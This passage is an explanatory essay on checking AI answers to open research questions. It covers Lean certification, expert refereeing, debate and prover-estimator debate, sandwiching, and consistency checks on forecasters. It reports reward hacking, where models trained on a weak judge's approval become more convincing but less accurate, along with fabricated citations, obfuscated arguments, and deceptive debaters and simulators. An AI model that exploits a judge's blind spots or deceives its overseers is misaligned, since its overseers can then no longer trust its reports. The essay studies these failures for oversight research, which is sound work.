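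In an earlier test that had looked more encouraging, human reviewers and the validator both judged four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions. They agreed on every answer from three of the models, but full agreement was easy to reach because all of those answers were wrong and both rejected them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fourth model, gave the only correct answer. The validator accepted three of its answers and the reviewers accepted one.

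Among the wrong answers that the validator accepted, many cited papers that do not exist. The validator could not look them up, so it could judge only whether the citations were plausible. Other answers passed because they claimed very little. For example, when asked whether an algorithm always runs quickly on a certain class of problems, o3 replied that nobody knows, and the validator accepted this. So vague answers can do well with a judge that mainly looks for errors.

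One answer that the reviewers rejected may have been the most useful of all. An asker remembered a 1970s story about a man who wakes from suspended animation to find society in ruins, and o3-pro's answer was *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. The reviewers marked it as incorrect, partly because it contained invented details such as the book's length. A person on Stack Exchange later cited that answer and reached the same conclusion, which the asker accepted. The reviewers' standard was reasonable, but someone who wanted only the title would have counted the answer as an eleventh success.

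### What a Lean proof certifies

A judge avoids the base-rate problem if *f*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is zero, because its precision is then 100% however rare right answers are. *UQ* notes that some fields allow checks that come closer to this than a language model's opinion can. For example, a programmer can run code against difficult test cases, and a physicist can check that units match or that energy is conserved. The strongest such check is a formal proof.

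Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's axioms and what the proof has already established. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement at its head follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) says that the certificate moves trust from the model to the kernel. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the original question.

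That reading can be difficult. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when formalising it, an AI system could refute the formal statement in one line, since 2 is even and the smallest sum of two primes is 4. Lean would correctly accept the refutation, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be unresolved. Lean's conventions can also cause subtler errors. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 - 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a paper may change meaning.

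It also matters who writes the formal statement, because when a system or its developer formalises a result after finding it, the statement may drift from the original problem towards what the proof shows. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems from an internal version of its model Astra. The company says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Lean proofs do not guarantee that all ten results prove what they claim to, though he added that things looked good so far.

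The main weakness of checking answers with Lean is recall, because a correct argument that nobody has managed to formalise fails the test along with the incorrect ones.

### Whether the answer is new

A correct proof may still repeat a known result. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of them remain open. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten of these. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions that were already published, and the executive who had made the claim deleted his post.

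The dispute was over whether the system had discovered the answers or found them in print, not whether they were correct. "Open" on such a list means that its maintainer knows of no solution, though one may exist. An oracle that reliably found forgotten proofs would be valuable to anyone who wants the answers. But finding them shows skill at searching, and someone who mistook it for skill at discovery would expect too much of the system on problems with no published solution. Mentat reports that in May 2026 Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified an OpenAI model's counterexample to a question Erdős posed in 1946.

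Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems settles in advance, as far as anyone can, how each problem is worded and whether a solution would be new. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each problem comes with a Lean version, so an AI system has to prove or disprove a statement that it did not write (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each system gets one attempt per problem, limited to 72 hours and $300. Of the five AI systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

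That score is unusually easy to interpret because it means that two proofs passed a judge that almost never accepts a bad one, on questions with no known answer when the benchmark appeared. It doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra is right about open mathematics in general, because Bloom selected the questions for difficulty and the budget limited the search. People also can't state every question they care about in 68 lines of Lean.

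Another Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses problems that nobody has solved when they are added but whose solutions a purpose-built program can check. Epoch AI records on a problem's page when the program accepts an answer, but *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the headline count rises only after a mathematician confirms the solution. This confirmation guards against flaws in the checking program, which a system could exploit by chance or through repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a success on a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian and a co-author published in 2019 and had since tried several times to prove without success. Brian plans to write up the solution for publication.

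### Proofs that people have to read

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose, and checking prose takes much more work. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, measures how well AI systems write such proofs. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but whose solutions they have not published. The problems are therefore not fully open, but only a small group knows the answers.

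The organisers released the first ten problems in February 2026. In their own trials, leading models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI then ran an internal model on the same problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on expert feedback, at least six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

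For the second round, the organisers ran the tests and arranged the grading themselves. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems and obtained 39 solutions (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each solution to two or three of 30 specialist referees, who rated it essentially flawless, needing minor or major revisions, or fit only for rejection. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution earned one of the top two ratings. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven problems basically right.

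The referees' comments help explain why prose proofs are so slow to check. The AI systems tended to work through routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Some cited papers for results that the papers did not contain. A reader who samples a few steps of such a proof will mostly see careful, correct work. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find the gap in one argument, though they are a good way to estimate the error rate across many answers.

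The referees had to do this work even though they had a correct proof, because an AI system may take a different route from the human author. In three of the problems, at least one system did. For a problem about stochastic partial differential equations, one system found a correct new approach that impressed the referees. They could not have confirmed that it was correct by comparing it with the author's solution.

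The second round also allows a rough estimate of how much time expert checking takes. If all 30 referees attended both days of the grading meeting, they spent a combined 60 working days on 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, or about a day and a half per solution.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Checking them all at First Proof's rate would take about 1,100 days of expert work, and many of them concern much harder problems than First Proof's. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, whereas experts typically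 need months or years to review a major result.

These figures complicate the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. The idea is most convincing when the same person does both. Any mathematician, for example, would find it easier to read a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture than to discover one. With an oracle, a machine finds the answer and people check it. If the machine is fast enough, checking takes longer than finding, even though checking each answer is still easier for people than discovering it would have been.

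Lean lets machines do part of the checking. Many of the 722 manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has said that it will add more, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors. The independent group of mathematicians that advised the company on the release has not endorsed the findings. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. He argues that the checking must already be quite good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more. This is weak evidence so soon after the release, because experts will need months to read the manuscripts.

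The number of failed attempts matters too. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. In October OpenAI gave a figure of about 4,000 problems. Suppose that the model produced a proof for each one, that 10% of the proofs were correct, and that an informal review accepted 90% of the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. The review would pass 360 correct proofs and 72 wrong ones, so even with a very good reviewer, a sixth of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If only 2% of the proofs were correct, about half of the accepted ones would be wrong. This problem barely affects Lean proofs of well-chosen statements, so it matters which manuscripts have them.

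### Research without formal proof

Most research questions have no equivalent of Lean. An AI system can write code for an experiment, and a computer can confirm that the code runs, but somebody still has to judge whether the experiment answers the question and whether the results support the conclusion.

Suppose some researchers have finished a study but not published it. They put its question to an AI system that can run its own experiments, then judge the system's report themselves. Their study found that a new way of training models improves accuracy, but the system tried the method on different data and reports no improvement. The researchers know the question better than any outsider, but they have already answered it in their own way. A report they reject may be wrong, or it may be defensible and differ from their finding because the method helps only on some data.

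First Proof's referees had a clearer task. They were independent specialists who did not know which system had written a solution, and they gave most weight to whether the proof was correct. Specialists who had not worked on the unpublished study, and did not know which result came from people, could help tell a wrong report from a defensible one, but their judgments would still be opinions rather than the kind of proof Lean gives.

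## When the system knows more than its judge

When a report has no formal proof, specialists have to judge it by what they know about the subject, and an advanced AI system may know more than they do. A sceptic could therefore argue that nobody can score an oracle on the questions where people most need one.

### The argument that a judge must match the system

The argument has three premises:

1. To score an answer, a judge must be able to tell whether it is right.
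2. To tell whether an answer is right, a judge must be able to answer the question without the system.
3. A judge who can answer the question without the system does not need the system.

If all three are true, people can score an oracle only on questions for which they do not need it.

A system can be useful even to a judge who could answer the questions without it, because it can save time and money. A hospital whose radiologists can read every scan may still want a system that reads them in seconds, and it can pay the radiologists to check a sample of the results. This kind of check doesn't work for open questions, which nobody can yet answer.

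A judge can make many mistakes and still give informative scores, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. But if a system learns which wrong answers the judge accepts, right answers may no longer tend to score higher.

The sceptic's argument depends most on the claim that a judge must be able to match the system. This is false for factorisations and formal proofs, which people can check without being able to find them. In a talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, gives the harder example of choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. The effects may take years to appear, so the asker can't check the result, and an asker without medical training can't check the reasoning either.

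Researchers have three main methods for evaluating answers when the system knows more than the judge. The judge can split the question into small parts, get help from an AI assistant, or listen to two systems argue for opposite answers. None of these methods requires the judge to be able to answer the whole question alone.

### Splitting a question into parts

Someone who can't judge advice about eye surgery can still judge answers to smaller questions, such as which risks the most recent clinical trial mentions. They only have to read the trial. Stuhlmüller proposes breaking the large question into smaller ones until a judge can evaluate each part, then using those verdicts to judge the larger answers. He calls this factored evaluation.

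He demonstrates this with Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. Two people read a long article about it. One tries to give the judge accurate answers, and the other tries to trick the judge. The judge, who has not read the article, has to decide whether the approach had fundamental problems or could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it.

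Both sound plausible, so the judge asks for the best argument in favour of one of them. This leads to the claim that the television programme *MythBusters* proved a pykrete boat is possible. The judge then asks whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quotes a passage in which the makers built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The judge can see that only the second quotation answers the question, and can work back from there to the original choice.

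The demonstration shows how the method works, but not how often it succeeds. Small errors accumulate. If an answer depends on 50 parts and the judge is right about each of them 99% of the time, the judge will be right about all 50 only about 61% of the time (0.99^50), assuming the errors are independent. The number of parts also grows quickly. If each question splits into four, five levels of splitting leave the judge with 1,024 small questions (4^5).

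Some questions may also be hard to split into parts that a judge could check separately. For example, a reader's sense that a novel's narrator is lying may come from the whole book rather than from any one page.

### Giving the judge an assistant

A judge who knows too little to assess an answer might be able to get the missing knowledge from an AI system, even an unreliable one. To test this, researchers need a task on which the system does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people use the system to do the task without help from experts, and the experts then score the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021, and it is called sandwiching because the system's ability lies between those of the two groups.

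*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version that used existing answer keys in place of experts. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. One task used exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. The other gave participants only five minutes for questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people worked on each task and discussed the questions with a chat assistant that often made mistakes.

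With the assistant's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. This suggests they could recognise many right answers that they could not have found themselves, which is evidence against the claim that a judge must match the system. But the assistant was not deceptive, and it was weak enough for people to improve on its answers. People who overrule a much stronger system may make its answers worse.

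Later researchers wanted questions on which the judge would depend more heavily on the system. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes one such set, GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released that year. People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote questions that other specialists in their subfield could answer. Scientists from other fields did poorly even when they spent half an hour or more searching the web. A judge in their position can't make up for missing expertise by searching, so any help has to come from the system they are judging.

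### Two systems arguing opposite answers

If the judge has to rely on a system that may be wrong or deceptive, a second system can point out the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. This depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

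Debate can also reduce the number of small questions a judge has to answer. If a full breakdown has five levels and produces 1,024 small questions, two debaters can agree on most points and follow one disputed claim down through the levels, so the judge settles only one question.

Many experiments use a passage that the debaters can read and the judge can't. Suppose the passage is a long story about a smuggling trial, and the question is whether the captain knew before sailing that his cargo was stolen. Alice argues that he did, and Bob argues that he didn't. Both can show the judge short quotations, which software checks against the story.

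Alice begins by quoting what the captain told the inspector, "I knew the crates were stolen." This looks decisive, but Bob quotes the sentence before it, "To save the boy, he told the inspector a lie." Alice replies that the captain had examined the crates the night before he sailed, quoting "he went down to the hold and counted them." Bob then quotes the rest of that sentence, "but he did not lift a lid." The judge now has good reason to choose Bob's answer, having read only a few lines of the story.

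If the judge had heard only from Alice, the judge would probably have got it wrong, even though all her quotations were real. The judge's confidence in Bob's answer also depends on Alice, because she had every reason to quote any line showing that the captain knew.

Bowman reports an experiment of this kind with people in every role, including debaters from New York University's competitive debate team. After months of practice, judges reached about 84% accuracy. That was about 10 percentage points better than judges did in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. But judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, which Bowman found worrying because the participants had put so much effort into being careful.

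*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment on consultancy, in which a single adviser makes its case to a judge with no opponent. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and became less accurate as a result.

Debates between AI systems gave mixed results. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the passage that the questions were about. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also tested judges that had the same information as the debaters, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Debate did not consistently help those judges do better than they did when answering the questions directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al.,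 2026).

In the smuggling story, Bob wins by showing the judge a sentence that settles the question. When nobody knows the answer, there may be no such sentence, and a debater has to help the judge reason better about evidence everyone can already see.

### Debate with stronger models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate can help when the judge sees everything. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

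Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. In one of those three, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, by 14 points. A critic can therefore make a judge much better at scoring solutions to puzzles it mostly can't solve.

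Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, critics made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers, without making them much more likely to reject right ones. When a fifth of the answers are right, a drop of that size can raise precision from 50% to about 65%.

Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers and the judges tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Where debate worked, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could check that claim. Debate therefore seems to help by giving the judge a specific objection to check, which is easier than deciding whether a program is right. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

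Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether a critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible, but comparing the critic with the judge requires questions with known answers, and the result may not hold for open questions. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on facts about science and technology that most people don't know. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, and each spoke three times. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

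| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues take the human result as support for debate, but it is weaker than it looks. People started almost nine points below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by that much. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which puts the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy at roughly 47% to 68%, so they may have ended up no better than chance. People who heard a single consultant started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy, and they ended at 49%.

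Most of the AI judges knew many of the answers before the debate, so their results are less informative about judges who lack that knowledge. The accuracy of Gemma, one of the smallest models tested, fell from 72% to about the level of guessing after it heard both sides, so a debate can evidently make a weak judge less accurate.

Weak judges may do better when the systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step and give the judge the outcome. Cooperation improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but reduced them by about 3% for stronger ones. The weak judges may have found an agreed line of reasoning easier to follow than a debate. But if both consultants make the same mistake, neither has a reason to point it out.

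### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how a judge's success changes as the difference in ability increases. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. A player whose rating is *D* points higher than an opponent's has an expected win rate of

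1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

so a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons.

In one study, many models debated and judged questions from TruthfulQA, a set based on common misconceptions. More capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at misleading a judge. If this pattern continued, improving the judge would help even if the debaters improved too.

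The researchers then used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the debaters were 400 points ahead of the original judge and intermediate models each helped supervise a stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who picked a side at random. This estimate depends on straight lines fitted to a limited set of models, all from 2025 or earlier. Still, it suggests that debate may help a judge who is slightly behind the debaters but do almost nothing for one who is far behind.

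### Answers trained to convince

In most of these experiments, the models had not been trained on the judge's verdicts, but developers often do train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more of the kinds of answers they rate highly. If people approve some wrong answers, the model can raise its score by giving more answers like them.

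Suppose again that 20 of every 100 answers are right, and that the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing without making any more answers right, and the judge now accepts 60% of the wrong ones. The total number of accepted answers rises from 32 to 64, but precision falls from 50% to 25%. A developer without an answer key would see only the rise in approval.

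*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues (2024) as showing that training on human approval can produce answers that are convincing but factually flawed. RLAIF is the same kind of training with an AI judge in place of people. "Reward hacking" means raising the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues observed this in mathematics. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. As training continued, the judge's scores rose while the model's accuracy fell.

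In another version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and it received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. The judge then remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. This form of debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the right answers.

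The judge could solve only about 67% of these problems itself, so both methods produced a model that was better than its judge. This is further evidence that a judge need not be as capable as the system. But without a critic, the developer would have needed an answer key to know when to stop training. The critic is therefore more useful for keeping accuracy stable than for raising peak accuracy by two points.

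In early trials of debate, critics won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer objections, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this with a limit of at most 150 words, though this can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think that without such measures, training with debate would probably teach models to exploit the judge.

People have a similar weakness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. On political issues, the AI systems shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

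The AI systems seem to have won mainly by presenting more information. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and their advantage over the best human group disappeared when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. Listeners were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05).

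This is evidence against any scoring method that asks people how convincing or informative an answer was. It is weaker evidence against debate, because the listeners heard only one persuader, with no opponent to challenge false claims, and were giving opinions on policy rather than trying to find a correct answer. Most of the effect faded within months, but a judge who scores an answer straight after reading it would do so before the effect had faded.

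### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can help the judge only by finding the mistake in the opponent's argument. But in an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion rests on so many small claims that neither debater can tell which one is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

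Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows from the fast test that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one, so he has to guess which range to challenge. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until the judge can check a single number by division. If only one of the original ranges contains a factor, Bob has a one-in-ten chance of picking it, and he needs similar luck in every round. He will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a factor, and the judge will side with Alice.

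In this example, the judge could avoid the problem by running the fast test, but most long arguments about medicine or history have no such test. The judge also can't take Bob's word that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

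### How prover-estimator debate works

In their solution, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He gives a probability for each smaller claim, and Alice then has to show that he is wrong.

In the prime example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but gives almost no chance to Alice's conclusion, which requires all ten to be true. Alice earns points by picking a claim and correctly saying whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

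But Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. Suppose she picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, and somebody checks the range. She gains 10 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 90 if it is false. Her obfuscated argument therefore gains her nothing on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0).

In the full version, Alice picks one of the smaller claims and divides it again. Each round compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's expected gains from a false argument small with only moderately more computing power than she has. He doesn't have to know the truth about every part, as long as his probabilities are good enough that Alice can't find a mistake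 in them.

An honest Alice can win only if she can divide her claim into parts that she can answer correctly, people judge the smallest parts correctly, and her argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts don't create a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

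Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so *ρ* = 4. An argument that needs ten claims to be true has *ρ* = 10, because a 1% doubt about each claim could add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

The proof guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of division. With five levels, this is about 1/4,000 for the drug argument and 1/1,000,000 for an argument that needs ten claims at every level. Training would have to be sensitive to rewards this small. The bound on Bob's computation also grows steeply with the number of parts, *q*, because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Each division therefore has to produce very few parts.

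These results are mathematical and don't show that real models would learn the strategies in the proof. Three of the authors later found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

If an honest Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give up some recall in this way to protect precision, because the method can't tell true conclusions from false ones when the argument is unstable. The method saves the most work when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of parts, as it can be when many separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. It is less suited to a long chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right.

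## Consistency and agreement as evidence of truth

In prover-estimator debate, the prover earns points by showing that the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent, and for most of the claims nobody has to know the truth. People can make similar comparisons without a debate by asking an oracle several related questions and checking whether the answers could all be true, or by asking several oracles the same question and checking whether they agree.

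### What a contradiction proves

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a manuscript was written before 1400, and it answers yes. In a separate conversation, someone asks whether the same manuscript was written in 1400 or later, and it again answers yes. An evaluator can tell that one of these answers is false without asking a historian to date the manuscript, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

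Over many questions, contradictions set a minimum error rate. If the oracle answers 1,000 pairs, each made up of a question and its opposite, and contradicts itself on 100 of them, exactly one answer in each of those 100 pairs is wrong, so at least 100 of its 2,000 answers (5%) are wrong. The answers in each of the other 900 pairs are consistent, so they are either both right or both wrong. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

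The separate conversations matter. An oracle that can see its first answer can match the second to it without knowing anything about manuscripts.

### A sure profit from inconsistent probabilities

Many answers come as probabilities, which can be inconsistent without flatly contradicting each other. Suppose an oracle gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass this year and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. Someone who treats these as fair prices would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever happens, losing 20p.

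If both probabilities were 40%, the bettor would buy the two tickets for 80p and collect £1. In general, if the oracle gives *p* for an event and *q* for its negation, the sure profit is |*p* + *q* − 1| pounds, which is zero only when the two add up to 100%. A sure profit proves that at least one probability is wrong, but the right figure for the bill passing could be 60%, 40% or something else.

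This simple profit is a crude measure of inconsistency. An oracle that gives 50% and 60% loses 10p, and so does one that gives 89% and 1%, although the second is arguably much further out, since 1% should have been 11%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead calculate the sure profit in a market with logarithmic payoffs:

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

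This gives about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, 0.04 for the bill, and 0.06 for 89% and 1%. They count 0.01 or more as a failure, which allows for small random differences between runs.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to systems whose individual answers people can't easily score. They looked for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers.

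One system was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and no person can reliably correct those ratings. But if a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. Rotating or mirroring 200,000 such positions shifted Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in about 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or roughly 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero once that move was made.

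Large errors were rare enough that a small random check would probably miss them. An algorithm that searched specifically for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. The probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 11% of pairs, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5. A harder check used Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. GPT-4 failed it badly 59% of the time and GPT-3.5 69%. These models are long out of date, but the pattern suggests that as systems improve, simple checks become uninformative before harder ones do.

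For the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each suspect's record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Judges who disagree about who deserves bail can still agree that an extra felony shouldn't help a suspect get it. Consistency checks can therefore find faults even on questions where people disagree about what would settle the answer, such as whether sixteen-year-olds should vote.

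### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency might help a developer choose between forecasters before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight language models, using resolved questions whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended. They ran ten consistency checks and compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

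| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

In the conditional-probability check, a forecaster that gives a bill a 50% chance of passing, and a 40% chance that a court will strike it down if it passes, must give a 20% chance that both will happen. This check tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check was useless or worse on the news questions. With a second measure of inconsistency, the combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66. For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on a general-knowledge benchmark correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

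These results are encouraging, but they compare only a few forecasters, and only on their overall performance. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if consistency were no guide to the accuracy of any particular forecast. A developer could use the correlation as rough evidence about which model to prefer, but the person asking the question couldn't use it to decide whether to believe the 60%.

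The correlation also weakens if someone tries to exploit it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that also answers related questions and then adjusts its probabilities to remove the sure profit. For the bill, it would replace 60% and 60% with 50% and 50%, which removes the contradiction without adding any information about the bill. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the check used to adjust them, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

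### How an oracle can be consistent and wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check, since its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100%. It also gives the same answer however someone words the question. But it fails the conditional-probability check, because the probability of A times the probability of B given A is 25%, and it answers 50% for A and B together.

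Consistency checks cannot catch an oracle that answers every question from a novel in which Napoleon won at Waterloo. If the novel has no contradictions, all the answers could be true together, and no bettor could make a sure profit by betting against them, but they are still wrong wherever the novel departs from history.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a more worrying case, a human simulator that reports what a person would believe. If that person's beliefs are consistent, the simulator's answers are too, so further questions won't expose the theft of the diamond unless one of them introduces a fact that conflicts with the camera footage.

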